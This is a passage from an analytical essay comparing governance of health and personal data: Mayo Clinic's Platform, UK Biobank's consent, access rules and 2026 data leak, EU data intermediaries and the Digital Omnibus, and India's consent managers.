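Removing details that identify patients can also remove details that researchers need. MedCity News attributes this worry to Goyal in the headline of its interview with him, but the remarks it quotes are mostly about privacy. Goyal considers it "not sufficient" to remove identifiers from a list, because someone with enough computing power can identify a patient from what is left.

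Mayo's software therefore replaces the identifying details with those of a fictitious person, shifts the dates by a random amount and keeps the clinical notes. If newspapers reported that Goyal was in a car crash on a certain day, nobody could find his record by searching for that date. Goyal values the notes because they explain why a doctor made a diagnosis, which lists of drugs and test results often do not.

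The date shift barely affects Pulseworth, since the gap between each patient's ECG and ultrasound stays the same, but it would ruin a study of whether heart attacks become more common during heatwaves. The rule about ten people probably does more harm, mostly to people with rare diseases. If only four patients in the database have a condition, Mayo has to blur or leave out whatever makes them stand out, which may be what a researcher wanted to study.

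Farrugia gives examples of how useful the Platform's data still is. One Mayo team used it to emulate a randomised trial comparing the drugs warfarin and aspirin. Preparing and checking the data took months, while the original trial took 12 years. Another team simulated a liver disease in 10,000 synthetic patients and found survival patterns nearly identical to those of 1,400 real ones.

A chief executive chose these successes to mention, and neither Farrugia nor Goyal quantifies what is lost through de-identification. Mayo could measure the loss fairly easily for a particular task, because it has both the original and the de-identified data and could train the same model on each.

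### Sixteen companies

In June 2020 the health news site STAT reported that, over two years, 16 companies had gained access to de-identified data about Mayo's patients. The article, reproduced in full in Awesome Capital's *Mayo sharing patient data with firms fuels AI innovation, concern over consent* (2020), says that Mayo had not told the patients about these deals or asked for their consent. Mayo would not name eight of the companies or release the contracts. It had earned less than $5 million from the deals, compared with total revenue of more than $13 billion a year. However, its shares in some of the companies might be worth much more later.

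Kayte Spector-Bagdady, a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Michigan, told STAT that patients have two main worries about such deals. One is that somebody will identify them by combining their medical data with other information, such as the location of their phones. The other is that hospitals and companies will make money from their data. She also thinks it is disrespectful to use people's data without permission. Her university had decided that the standard form patients sign when they come in for treatment did not justify commercial use of their records, even de-identified ones. That decision prevents companies from using many years of old records.

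Andy Danielsen, who chaired Mayo's investment arm, answered that Mayo shared data to improve care for future patients. He said Mayo had a moral obligation to use "data we've been entrusted with," including with companies. He also said Mayo was reviewing its consent forms and might tell patients more or let them opt out in some circumstances. Mayo was also setting up a patient committee to vet deals and had begun keeping data inside the enclave instead of sending it out.

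The enclave addresses only the first of the two worries. As for the committee, Mayo created a board of patients from the Rochester area in 2021, which had 11 members when the National Academy of Medicine described it. Its role is only to advise on AI projects and data sharing. Mayo also runs a larger opinion panel on AI and data stewardship.

It is less clear what became of the review of consent. In 2026 Goyal told HealthTech that Mayo had wanted a consent model "built for maximal value extraction". He said he meant better care for patients, but the wording was unfortunate because critics accuse Mayo of exploiting patients. He did not mention opting out. Earlier that year he had told MedCity News that the Platform helps drug companies find suitable patients in the de-identified data, after which Mayo recruits them to give tissue samples. Mayo asks these patients about the tissue only after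 it and the company have searched their records.

MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026) reports that Traci Tamiko Eto, who had led Mayo's compliance work on AI, sued the clinic in July 2026, claiming that it retaliated against her and fired her for raising concerns. She alleges that in early 2024 she warned her supervisors that Mayo's internal reviewers had not properly examined some of the Platform's de-identification processes. According to the lawsuit, a supervisor did not dispute this, but replied that sending the matter back to the review board would slow research and make Mayo lose its competitive advantage. Mayo said that its research follows the law and respects patients' privacy, and declined to comment on the case. So far these are one side's allegations in an employment dispute, but they show how much patients, who cannot inspect the process themselves,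 depend on Mayo's own staff to notice a problem.

### What a patient can do about it

US law allows much of this without consent. Under HIPAA, a hospital can use identifiable records for treatment, billing and its own operations without asking the patient. It can use them for research if a review board waives the requirement for the patient's permission. It can also make a de-identified copy of them, which HIPAA does not cover. Selling identifiable records usually requires the patient's written authorisation, so companies like Pulseworth depend on de-identification. If a court found that Mayo's de-identification process did not meet the legal standard, HIPAA would apply to the resulting copy too, and Mayo would need another legal ground for letting companies use it.

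HIPAA doesn't let patients sue over violations. A patient can complain to the federal health department, which can investigate and fine the hospital, and a state attorney general can also take the hospital to court. Patients who want to sue have to rely on other law, such as contract or state privacy law.

Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed twice at the University of Chicago's hospital in 2015, sued the university and Google in 2019 in *Dinerstein v. Google*. The university had since given Google several years of patients' records for research on predicting medical events. It had removed the names but left in the dates of treatment and some doctors' notes. Dinerstein argued, among other things, that the university had broken its promises about privacy, and that Google knew enough about people's movements to work out whose records these were.

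A trial judge dismissed the case in 2020, mainly because the plaintiff had not shown that he had lost any money. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that he could not bring the case in federal court. He had not claimed that Google had identified him or tried to, and Google's contract with the university forbade it from trying. The court considered the risk that Google might one day identify him too speculative to count as an injury.

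A Mayo patient would probably have a weaker case than Dinerstein. Mayo shifts the dates that were Dinerstein's best evidence, and a company in the enclave doesn't get a copy of the records to combine with other data. The decision does not bind the federal courts in Minnesota, which are in a different circuit, but they would probably take it seriously. A beneficiary of a legal trust is in a much stronger position, because a disloyal fiduciary has to give up her profit even if she would have made the same profit by acting honestly, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Rukhadze*.

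Minnesota gives patients somewhat more protection than HIPAA does. State law lets them object to the release of their records to outside researchers and sue for damages if someone releases a record without authority. Allina Health, another Minnesota hospital group, seems to apply the rule about researchers broadly. Its *Use Disclosure PHI Research Policy* covers de-identified records as well as identifiable ones. When staff give de-identified data to outside researchers, they must leave out patients who refused, according to Allina's *Minnesota Research Authorization (MRA) Decision Tree* (2023).

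Allina may be more cautious than the law requires, and Mayo may handle refusals differently. A court would also have to decide whether a hospital "releases" a record when it lets a company work on a de-identified version inside an enclave. If the patient won that argument, she would still have to show that the release harmed her.

### Mayo in the role of trustee

Mayo already does much of a trustee's daily work. It decides who may use the data and for what, negotiates terms, checks what leaves the enclave and can shut out a company that breaks the rules. Because Mayo has the records, it can do this more effectively than Ruth's trustee in the earlier example, who would hold only legal rights against a supermarket. A data trust with enough money could copy the enclave almost unchanged.

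The first thing Mayo's arrangement lacks is independence, because Mayo supplies the data, approves the companies that use it and owns shares in some of them. Suppose Pulseworth's model is better than the one sold by Anumana, a Mayo spin-off, and Pulseworth asks for another year of access. An independent trustee would ask whether extending access was good for patients. Mayo's committee may well ask the same, but Mayo could lose money if the answer is yes. Trust law would not let a trustee with this conflict of interest make the decision without the beneficiaries' informed consent or some other authority. Mayo's board of governors has a say in the decision, and the patients on the advisory board cannot dismiss or overrule the governors.

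The arrangement also lacks a duty to patients that they can enforce. Goyal calls the data an asset "that we are stewarding on behalf of our patients", which is close to how a trustee would describe it. But the people who run an American non-profit generally owe their legal duties to the organisation and its mission, and the state attorney general supervises them. Doctors owe more to the patients they treat. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that a doctor had to tell a leukaemia patient about his financial interest in research on the man's cells, although the patient could not claim the cells as his property. A duty owed by a whole hospital to everyone in a de-identified database would go well beyond that ruling.

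Patients also have no obvious way to leave the Platform. Switching to another hospital does not remove their old records from it.

Mayo has a steady income, which none of the British pilots found. Shares, licences and subscriptions help pay for the enclave and the staff who check what leaves it, and they also give Mayo a reason to approve more projects.

Mayo could fix part of this without moving any data by signing a contract that gives independent trustees the power to approve or refuse each company. The trustees could hold that power for the benefit of Mayo's patients, much as the trustee in the Telco example holds a contractual right of access. The patients could then sue the trustees for disloyalty. Mayo would have to accept that the trustees might sometimes turn away a company in which Mayo owned shares.

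## UK Biobank as a charity that stewards health data

People often cite UK Biobank, which holds health data and biological samples from about 500,000 British volunteers, as an example of a working data trust. It has trustees, a clear purpose, long-term funders and a committee that decides who may use the data, so it fits most of the Open Data Institute's 2018 definition. Everyone in UK Biobank signed a consent form for research, whereas Mayo Clinic let companies use its patients' records without asking the patients first.

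UK Biobank is a company and a registered charity. Wellcome, a large medical charity, helped to found it in 2003, according to Civil Society's *Research charity refers itself to ICO*. UK Biobank is not a trust over data or data rights. The company holds the database and the samples, and nobody manages the participants' data rights for them.

Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods (2021), in *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*, recount that two American scholars, Winickoff and Winickoff, discussed UK Biobank and argued for a charitable trust, which would be closer to a data trust. In a later version of the plan, the donors were the settlors, a foundation was the trustee, and a committee of donors advised the foundation. Michigan now manages its stored newborn blood spots in a similar way.

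### Whom the trustees serve

The directors of UK Biobank are also its charity trustees. Like other directors, they owe their fiduciary duties to the company, and because it is a charity, they must use its assets to further its purpose of health research for the public benefit. They do not owe a separate duty of loyalty to each participant. They can properly approve a study that would help future patients a great deal even if it would make some participants uneasy. They still have a strong practical reason to keep participants' confidence, since the project depends on it.

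*Characterizing core outcomes of responsible stewardship for human genomic data* (Rahimzadeh, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data stewards from data trustees. A data steward looks after data and controls access so that people can use it responsibly, while a data trustee is more of a representative or fiduciary for the people the data is about. UK Biobank's trustees are fiduciaries, but their role towards participants is closer to that of a steward.

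UK Biobank's board includes representatives of five funders, among them Wellcome, the Medical Research Council and Cancer Research UK, according to a report the charity published after a data breach (UK Biobank, 2026). These funders don't profit when the charity approves a project, but they exist to pay for research and naturally want researchers to use the data.

A participant can withdraw, use her rights under data protection law, complain to the data protection regulator, and claim compensation if a breach of that law harms her. Large group claims are difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to let one man claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users without showing what each of them had suffered. (That case was about an older statute.)

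If the trustees run the charity badly, participants mostly depend on the Charity Commission and the Attorney General to act, as with other charities. The Charities Act also lets a person "interested in the charity" bring a claim, usually with the Commission's permission, but it is not obvious that a participant qualifies.

### Joining and leaving

UK Biobank recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010. Each visited an assessment centre, answered questions about their health and habits, let staff take measurements, and gave samples such as blood. They also agreed that the charity could follow their health through their medical records, and that researchers at universities or companies anywhere in the world could use the data for "health-related research in the public interest".

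This is *broad consent*, which Ruth also gave to her data trust in the earlier example. Without it, UK Biobank would have had to contact half a million people about each of several thousand projects. It also meant that people agreed in 2008 to uses nobody could have explained to them then, such as training a large AI model on their diagnoses.

The charity consulted the public about the consent procedure before it began recruiting. According to Milne and colleagues, critics complained that these consultations did not let people question the project's basic assumptions or set the agenda. Other scholars had wanted participants' representatives on the charity's management bodies.

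Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and there are three levels of withdrawal:

- **No further contact.** The charity stops writing to the participant but continues to use her data and collect new health records. About 10,000 people have chosen this.
- **No further access.** It also stops collecting new records, but researchers can still use what it already has.
- **No further use.** It stops supplying the participant's data for new research and deletes her data and samples as far as it can. About 2,000 people have withdrawn completely.

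The levels of withdrawal are sensible, because someone who is tired of questionnaires can stop receiving them without taking her data out of cancer research. But even the third level cannot undo finished studies, and the charity has to rely on other institutions to delete any copies they hold. About 57,000 participants have died since joining and can no longer withdraw.

### Applying for data

The charity grants access only to genuine researchers who want the data for health-related research in the public interest. A researcher's institution must have a record of such research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background, and ethicists at Oxford review the applications. The Access Committee can refer a difficult case to an ethics committee or to a group of participants, who only advise.

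Some other British studies give participants more power. Milne and colleagues describe a long-running study of parents and children whose ethics committee can make decisions only when at least two participants are present. In the 100,000 Genomes Project, members of a participant panel sit on the committee that reviews requests for data.

A successful applicant's institution signs a standard, non-negotiable contract that normally lasts three years. The fee is typically a few thousand pounds, depending on how much of the data the project needs, and researchers also pay for computing. They must publish their findings, report every year and return their results for others to use. They may not sell the data, pass it to anyone unauthorised or use it for a different project. UK Biobank checks their publications against what they said they would do.

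The test has become less demanding in one respect. At first, researchers had to specify a question and received only the data needed to answer it. Since about 2017 they have also been able to ask for wide-ranging datasets to explore. This suits genetics and AI but gives the committee less to judge.

Until 2024, most researchers downloaded de-identified records to their own computers. The charity opened its Research Analysis Platform, a secure enclave like Mayo's, in 2021 for genome sequences that were too large to send out. In mid-2024 it made the platform the normal way to use all its data, with exceptions for some projects, such as those analysing scans.

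### Companies and the public interest

Commercial users have to meet the same test as universities. However, four companies that helped pay to sequence the participants' genomes could use the platform from late 2020, while everyone else had to wait until September 2021.

Companies can also add to the resource. EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026) reports that a British government-backed programme is paying IMU Biosciences to analyse 80,000 of the blood samples. The company plans to return the results to UK Biobank for other approved researchers to use.

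In November 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had let companies linked to the insurance industry use its data several times since 2020, although it had told the public early in the project that insurers would not get even anonymised data. The charity replied that it had made this promise before full recruitment began, and that the people who enrolled had received newer information saying companies could use de-identified data for health research. *The Observer* pointed out that the newer leaflets did not mention insurers or correct the earlier promise.

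The reply may well be right about consent, since a signed form counts for more than an old list of questions and answers. But a volunteer who remembered the promise had no reason to think it no longer applied. De-identified data can also help an insurer set prices for everyone, which is the harm Viljoen describes. UK Biobank recorded 31 withdrawals because of the story.

In 2024, *The Guardian* reported that a group promoting "race science" claimed to have UK Biobank's data, and the charity had to explain what it means by the public interest. UK Biobank replied that the group's statements were unreliable, and that one member had claimed to have access while still trying to get it. It said research should benefit "the health and wellbeing of society" and should not perpetuate stereotypes. This standard is reasonable, but the charity interprets it, and participants cannot appeal against its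 decisions.

### Training a disease model

The data suits AI because it covers the same people over many years. In September 2025, Shmatko and colleagues described a model called Delphi-2M in *Nature*. It uses a modified version of the design behind chatbots to predict a person's next diagnosis and when it will occur, rather than the next word in a text. They trained it on the medical histories of about 400,000 participants, along with details such as sex, weight and smoking.

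Delphi-2M estimates a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases, about as accurately as existing models that each predict one disease. The researchers tested it on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it, and it still predicted disease, though somewhat less accurately. It can also generate invented medical histories, which other researchers can use to train models without seeing real records. But the model has learned some of the oddities of its training data, such as the fact that everyone in UK Biobank had to survive to middle age to join.

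Few participants would object to this, and asking for consent one study at a time probably could not have produced it. But it is unclear how researchers should handle a trained model afterwards. UK Biobank's report says there is a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on individual records to reproduce them. If so, publishing the model could amount to publishing the data, which the contract forbids. But the contract also requires researchers to publish their findings and return their results, which seem to include trained models. The report calls for an urgent review of the problem but doesn't propose a rule.

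### Records for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that seemed relevant. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants. The records did not include names or addresses.

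UK Biobank traced the listings to projects at Chinese hospitals. One hospital said that a postgraduate had used a colleague's login, and another said that a temporary employee had done something similar. The third case is still partly unexplained. The charity banned the hospitals, and Alibaba removed the listings. The report says repeatedly that nobody is believed to have bought the data, but it also says that the charity could not verify much of what the hospitals told it. A contractor working for the charity obtained one of the datasets.

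The sellers could take data out of the platform without hacking it. The platform stopped researchers from downloading the original files but let them export their results, and nobody checked what those exports contained. A user could alter a table of participants' records and export it as her own analysis. Mayo says that it reviews what leaves its enclave, which UK Biobank did not do. The campaign group medConfidential had noticed the gap a month before the listings appeared, and its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) describes the platform as operating "seemingly without output checking".

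Earlier downloads are probably a larger problem. Between 2012 and 2024, more than 4,000 projects received copies of participants' data. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Researchers have also accidentally posted participants' data on public websites, usually by including it with analysis code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other people can then copy it without UK Biobank's knowledge.

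UK Biobank says it knows of no case in which someone identified a participant from the data without the participant's help. *The Guardian* had reported on a case in which the participant cooperated. UK Biobank accepts that someone could identify participants by combining the records with other information, and it wants experts to measure the risk, including the risk from the latest AI models.

The charity told the data protection regulator within three days, but its full board did not hear for a week. Participants heard on 23 April, when a minister told Parliament and the charity put a notice on its website. The charity sent emails and letters over the next two weeks, but many people had already learned the news from the media. By 22 May, 276 of the roughly 425,000 people the charity could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 of them had confirmed the request. This very small share suggests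 that most participants still support the project or at least don't feel strongly enough to leave.

### What changed

UK Biobank closed the platform to every researcher on 23 April. Its board set up an Oversight Committee and accepted all nine recommendations that the committee made in June. They include a dedicated security team, audits of institutions that should have deleted their data, and a check on everything that leaves the platform. In July the government published guidance on access to human genomic data.

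The committee criticised the charity for telling the board and the participants too slowly, but the committee was not very independent. Its chairman also chairs UK Biobank's audit and risk committee, and another member chairs the committee that approves access. The charity's general counsel, who is also its data protection officer, was the committee's secretary and one of the executives it interviewed. The charity's head of participant engagement chose the two participants the committee spoke to. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* calls the report "neither comprehensive nor forensic". That seems harsh, given how much embarrassing detail the report contains, but such complaints are to be expected when a body investigates itself.

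Researchers waited much longer to regain access than the charity first expected. In *UKB-RAP*, Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, announced a phased reopening from September (Collins, 2026). He said that researchers would at first be unable to take any results away. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. Researchers whose institutions had not confirmed deleting old data would not regain access, and those who posted participants' data with their code would face sanctions.

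By 22 October an outside firm had confirmed that the platform was secure, but the charity was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health records, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December briefing on the "staged reopening".

### GP records and bargaining power

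UK Biobank had already agreed in 2025 to build the missing check, as a condition of getting records from general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors. These records matter because they cover many illnesses that never lead to a hospital visit. Participants had consented to the use of their health records when they joined, but GP practices are the controllers of their patients' records, and for years the charity had these records for fewer than half of its participants. It received many more under emergency rules during the pandemic, but only for research on Covid-19.

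medConfidential complains that the authorities have since broken the promise that "pandemic only" data was for the pandemic only. UK Biobank's position is that the volunteers agreed to this kind of use long ago. Both can be right. A participant may have consented to the research while her doctor released the records on a narrower understanding.

NHS England would not allow GP records onto the platform until exports from it were checked. The charity accepted this condition but kept the platform open without this check for the data it already had, including participants' hospital diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The decision is understandable, since checking exports manually would have taken more than 80 full-time staff. But NHS England could insist on a check because the charity wanted its records, whereas participants had already handed over their data and could only stay or leave.

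If 50,000 UK Biobank participants had appointed a trustee with authority to withdraw them all, the trustee could have asked in 2024 what would stop a user from exporting records as results, and the charity would have had to take the question seriously. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted data trusts to create this kind of bargaining power. The trustee could not have retrieved the copies that researchers had downloaded since 2012, and might have held up good research by being too cautious.

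The charity's form has advantages over such a trust. One organisation could recruit half a million people, sign the same standard contract with every institution and support thousands of studies, without settling whether anyone can transfer data rights. None of the British pilots came close to this. UK Biobank could also give participants some of a trustee's protection without changing its legal form, by letting them elect members of the board and the Access Committee. Those members would still owe their duties to the charity's purpose, but they would take part when the board decided how much risk to accept with other people's records.

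## Data intermediaries under EU and Indian law

UK Biobank wrote its own rules for protecting participants' data and tightened them only after records appeared for sale. The EU and India have passed laws that regulate *data intermediaries*, the bodies that stand between data subjects and data users, and a public authority enforces the rules. Neither law relies on trust law, so an intermediary in the EU or India can start work before anyone settles whether Ruth could transfer her data rights to a trustee.

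### The rules for European intermediaries

The European Union's *Data Governance Act* (2022) covers three kinds of data intermediary. The first connects organisations that hold data with organisations that want it. The second connects individuals with data users, and can help the individuals use their GDPR rights, including access, erasure and the withdrawal of consent. The third is the data cooperative.

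The Act applies to services that are open to an indefinite number of participants and aim to create commercial relationships between them. It excludes cloud storage, closed groups of companies, and firms that collect data, improve it and license the result. Driver's Seat, the American drivers' cooperative, sold analysis of its members' data to transport planners, so European law might not treat that part of its business as intermediation. The Act also excludes services that mainly deal in copyright-protected content, which includes much of the text and pictures AI developers want.

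A new intermediary notifies the authority in its home country and can then start work anywhere in the EU without waiting for permission. It can use the official logo and call itself "recognised in the Union" only after the authority confirms that it complies with the rules.

Most of the important rules are about conflicts of interest. An intermediary may make data available to users but may not use it for any other purpose, so it cannot train its own model on people's receipts or sell profiles of them. It may charge for its services, but it may not give better terms to clients who also buy its other products. It must also run the service through a separate legal entity, so a software company that wants to become an intermediary must set up a subsidiary.

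This separation provides much less independence than a trustee has, because the software company can own the subsidiary. Van der Sloot and Keymolen worried that Google or Facebook might start a data trust, and under these rules either company could own an intermediary.

The Act comes close to imposing a trustee's duty of loyalty. According to one of its recitals (numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose), intermediaries between individuals and companies should "bear fiduciary duty towards the individuals". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create obligations on their own. The binding article requires an intermediary to act in people's best interest "where it facilitates the exercise of their rights", in particular by explaining to them, before they consent, how data users intend to use their data.

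A court could read the article broadly in light of the recital. On a narrow reading, the intermediary owes people good advice about their rights, but its duty to them when choosing which data users to introduce is less clear. Another recital warns against business models that encourage people to share more data than is good for them, but an intermediary that earns a fee for each transaction has an incentive to do this.

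Anyone can complain to the authority, alone or as part of a group. The authority can fine an intermediary and suspend or shut down its service, and a complainant can seek an independent review if the authority does nothing. The Act largely leaves compensation to national law and the contract between the intermediary and its customer.

If Ruth's trust moved to France and charged researchers for access to receipts, it would probably have to comply with these rules. It would also have to give data users access to its service on "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" terms. A general ban on advertising would probably meet that requirement, since it treats all advertisers alike. A trustee who turned down one company because she distrusted its managers would find her decision harder to justify, although people might want a trustee to make this kind of judgement.

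### Who has registered

In May 2026 the European Commission's register listed 33 intermediaries in eight countries. France had 12 and the Netherlands 10, while most member states had none. Two of the French entries, Health DataTrust and Hub One DataTrust, have "data trust" in their names, but that does not make them legal trusts. Judging by their names, quite a few intermediaries seem to serve a single industry, such as Space Data Marketplace and Real Data 4 Real Estate.

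The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes the two Spanish intermediaries. Beyond the Scope collects a person's documents about employment, tax, identity or debts from the platforms that hold them, checks them, and passes them on in real time, mostly to financial companies. Weber Economía y Salud runs a system for organisations to exchange data for economic, social and health research, and also deals with individuals who want to make their own data available.

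The service that *Beyond the Scope* describes is presumably convenient for a mortgage applicant, who wants the bank to have her documents and isn't asking anyone to negotiate over how the bank uses them. Delacroix and Lawrence designed data trusts for people who want better terms, and neither of the Spanish descriptions mentions bargaining.

### Data altruism

The Act has a separate scheme for *data altruism*, in which people and companies voluntarily share data for purposes such as medical research without seeking a reward. A recognised data altruism organisation must be a non-profit, be legally independent of any profit-making body, and keep its altruism work functionally separate from its other activities. It may use the data only for the purposes people agreed to, and must give them an easy way to withdraw. Each year it must tell the authority who used the data, what they found and what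 they paid.

UK Biobank works similarly, and a European equivalent could probably qualify. Its participants would get a regulator specifically for such organisations. The penalties are mild, however. An altruism organisation that keeps breaking the rules loses its label and its place on the register but, unlike a commercial intermediary, does not face fines under the Act.

In March 2025 the European Commission's *Registre de l’UE des organisations altruistes en matière de données reconnues* listed only one data altruism organisation, a Barcelona association called Datalog. Datalog had registered in February 2024, according to the Government of Spain's *National Public Register of Recognised Data Altruism Organisations*.

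Datalog collects data about cities for research on problems such as climate change and energy poverty. People can donate their data through a service called MiDATALOG, according to datos.gob.es. Researchers can experiment with synthetic or anonymised data, or work on real data in a secure enclave.

A non-profit that already collects data with people's consent can continue without registering. Registration would let it use a logo but would also impose duties. The Commission planned a rulebook with more detailed requirements but abandoned it for lack of interest, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake*.

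### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the Data Governance Act and move a shorter version of its rules into the Data Act. The proposal is part of the *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity, in which the Commission argues that the present rules are too strict for intermediaries to find "a sustainable financial model". That may be true, but the British pilots, which had no such rules to follow, didn't find one either.

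The proposal would change the position of intermediaries in several ways:

- Registration would become voluntary. An intermediary that did not want the official label could operate without notifying anyone. One that did want it would apply, and the authority would have 12 weeks to decide.
- A registered intermediary could sell additional services, such as analysis, without setting up a separate legal entity. Medium-sized and large firms would have to keep those services functionally separate and could provide them only at a client's explicit request. The largest platforms, which EU law calls gatekeepers, could not sell such extras, but the proposal does not stop them from registering as plain intermediaries.
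- Registered intermediaries would still have to act in people's best interest. But the new list of conditions omits several current ones, including a plan for insolvency, a log of activity and a tool for withdrawing consent. The recital about fiduciary duty would disappear with the old Act.
- The authority could still order an intermediary to stop breaking the rules and remove it from the register, but the new chapter does not repeat the current provisions on fines and closure.

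Altruism organisations would no longer have to follow a rulebook or submit annual reports, and the Commission would drop its plan for a standard European consent form. The Commission also wants to abolish an "obligation" on member states to have national policies on data altruism, though the Act makes these policies optional.

Another part of the Omnibus could do more damage to data trusts. It would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, when someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A supermarket could easily invoke this rule against a trustee who sent it 60,000 access requests to make it negotiate. Britain's regulator already takes a similar view of people who offer to drop a request in return for a benefit, but the Omnibus would write the idea into the GDPR itself.

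The European Commission presents the changes as a benefit to smaller businesses, and its *Digital package* lists voluntary "trust-marks" for intermediaries among the measures that would save those businesses time and money. The European Law Institute's *Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* endorses the simplification programme in general as timely, but its proposed redrafting concentrates on provisions other than those on intermediaries.

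European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, is the clearest opponent. In a position paper, EDRi (2026) objects to "a lighter trust architecture for intermediation and altruism" and thinks the Omnibus as a whole shifts control towards companies that hold data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* adds that voluntary registration could leave the label with little meaning, because it weakens the link between registration and the duty to provide safeguards.

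EDRi has the better argument for individuals. The intermediaries most likely to mislead people are the least likely to volunteer for supervision, and few people will know to look for a logo. The Commission's lighter rules seem reasonable for exchanges between companies, which can read a contract and pay a lawyer. All intermediaries that handle personal data would still have to obey the GDPR.

The proposal has not yet become law, so the Data Governance Act remains in force. In June 2026 the two European Parliament committees responsible for the proposal, civil liberties and industry, published a joint draft report. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) notes that it contains new rules on data intermediation and largely keeps the safeguards for data subjects' rights from an earlier civil liberties draft. The member states agreed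 their own position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council was about to negotiate a final text with the Parliament and the Commission, in talks known as "trilogues". National leaders had called in March for agreement by the end of 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU.

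### India's consent managers

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 creates a more limited kind of intermediary, the *consent manager*. This is a company that runs a platform where people can give, review and withdraw their consent, and it must register with a new regulator, the Data Protection Board. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025. India's central bank already licenses similar intermediaries, called account aggregators, to pass a customer's financial records between institutions with the customer's consent.

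The Act confusingly calls every controller a "data fiduciary", although the duties it gives controllers are mostly about notice, consent, security and deletion rather than loyalty. A supermarket in India is a data fiduciary simply because it decides how to use its customers' data. The consent manager, by contrast, has a duty of loyalty, since the rules require it to "act in a fiduciary capacity" towards the person whose consent it manages. This requirement is in the binding text, unlike the EU's reference to a fiduciary duty.

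The conflict-of-interest rules are also more detailed than the EU's. A consent manager must avoid conflicts with the companies that want people's data, and must have measures to prevent conflicts arising from its directors' or senior managers' jobs, shares or other financial interests in those companies. It must publish the names of shareholders who own more than 2% of it. Nobody can take control of it without the Board's approval, which protects people who sign up with an independent company from having an advertising firm buy it later.

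A consent manager must have a net worth of at least 20 million rupees (roughly $200,000), and an independent body must certify its platform. The capital requirement gives some assurance that the company will last, but most of the projects in the 2021 survey of data trusts relied on grants and might have struggled to meet it. The applicant must also be a company incorporated in India, so a legal trust cannot register as a consent manager.

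The most distinctive rule is that a consent manager must not be able to read the data that passes through its platform. It can record that a woman let a hospital send her test results to an insurer, but it can't see the results. This removes most of the temptation to misuse the data and leaves less for a thief to steal.

Under the timetable in the rules, registration opened in mid-November 2026. As of early December, about three weeks later, it is unclear whether the Board has registered any applicants. Most obligations on other companies, including those about consent, do not start until May 2027.

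### Withdrawing consent in Lyon and Pune

Suppose Marta in Lyon and Priya in Pune have each let a diet app see their supermarket receipts, Marta through a European intermediary and Priya through a consent manager. Both now want to withdraw their consent. The example is set after May 2027 to suit Priya's case, and Marta's intermediary follows the current European rules.

Marta withdraws her consent by pressing a button on her intermediary's website, which the Data Governance Act requires the intermediary to provide. The intermediary logs the request and passes it to the app company, which must stop any processing that depended on her consent. Her withdrawal does not make the company's earlier processing unlawful. Under the GDPR, she must make a separate request to have her old receipts deleted. The intermediary may advise her to do so, and it can help her with both requests.

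Priya does much the same on her consent manager's platform, if the app company has joined it. The consent manager must keep a record of her withdrawal for at least seven years and let her see it. The company must stop using her data within a reasonable time, make its contractors stop too, and delete the data unless a law requires keeping it. The rules themselves require companies to keep personal data and logs for at least a year in case the government needs them, so the company may still hold her receipts for some months after she withdraws consent.

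The women's positions differ more if something goes wrong. If the app company ignores Marta, she can complain to the data protection regulator or sue the company and claim compensation for any harm. If her intermediary never passed on the request, she can complain to the authority that supervises intermediaries and may also have a claim for breach of contract.

Priya has to complain to the company or consent manager that failed to meet its obligations to her before she can go to the Data Protection Board. The Board can fine a consent manager up to 500 million rupees, about $5 million, or cancel its registration. The fine goes to the government, and the Act provides no compensation for Priya.

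The Indian Trusts Act of 1882 might still let Priya claim a disloyal consent manager's profits, because it requires people "bound in a fiduciary character" to hand over what they gain by exploiting their position. But the 2023 Act bars civil courts from hearing matters that the Board has the power to decide, so a court might not hear her claim.

### What a private trust cannot do

A trust deed binds the trustee but not the supermarket, which never signed it. Indian law gives Priya a statutory right to withdraw consent through her consent manager, so a company on the platform cannot insist that she contact it herself. European law is weaker on this point because the Data Governance Act regulates the intermediary without obliging the supermarket to deal with it. Marta's intermediary therefore still depends on the ordinary GDPR rules on acting for someone else.

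Public enforcement is a clearer advantage of both laws. Ruth would have to find out that her trustee had been disloyal and then pay for a lawyer, whereas Marta and Priya can complain to an authority that can demand documents. A statute can also bind every intermediary in the market, including those that would not adopt its rules voluntarily, although the Omnibus would remove much of this advantage in Europe.

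Neither law lets an intermediary decide for its customers the way Ruth's trustee did when she turned down the snack company. A consent manager would show Priya such a request and wait for her answer. It cannot read the receipts, so it cannot check whether the researchers are asking for more detail than they need, and its job does not include negotiating better terms on behalf of 60,000 people.

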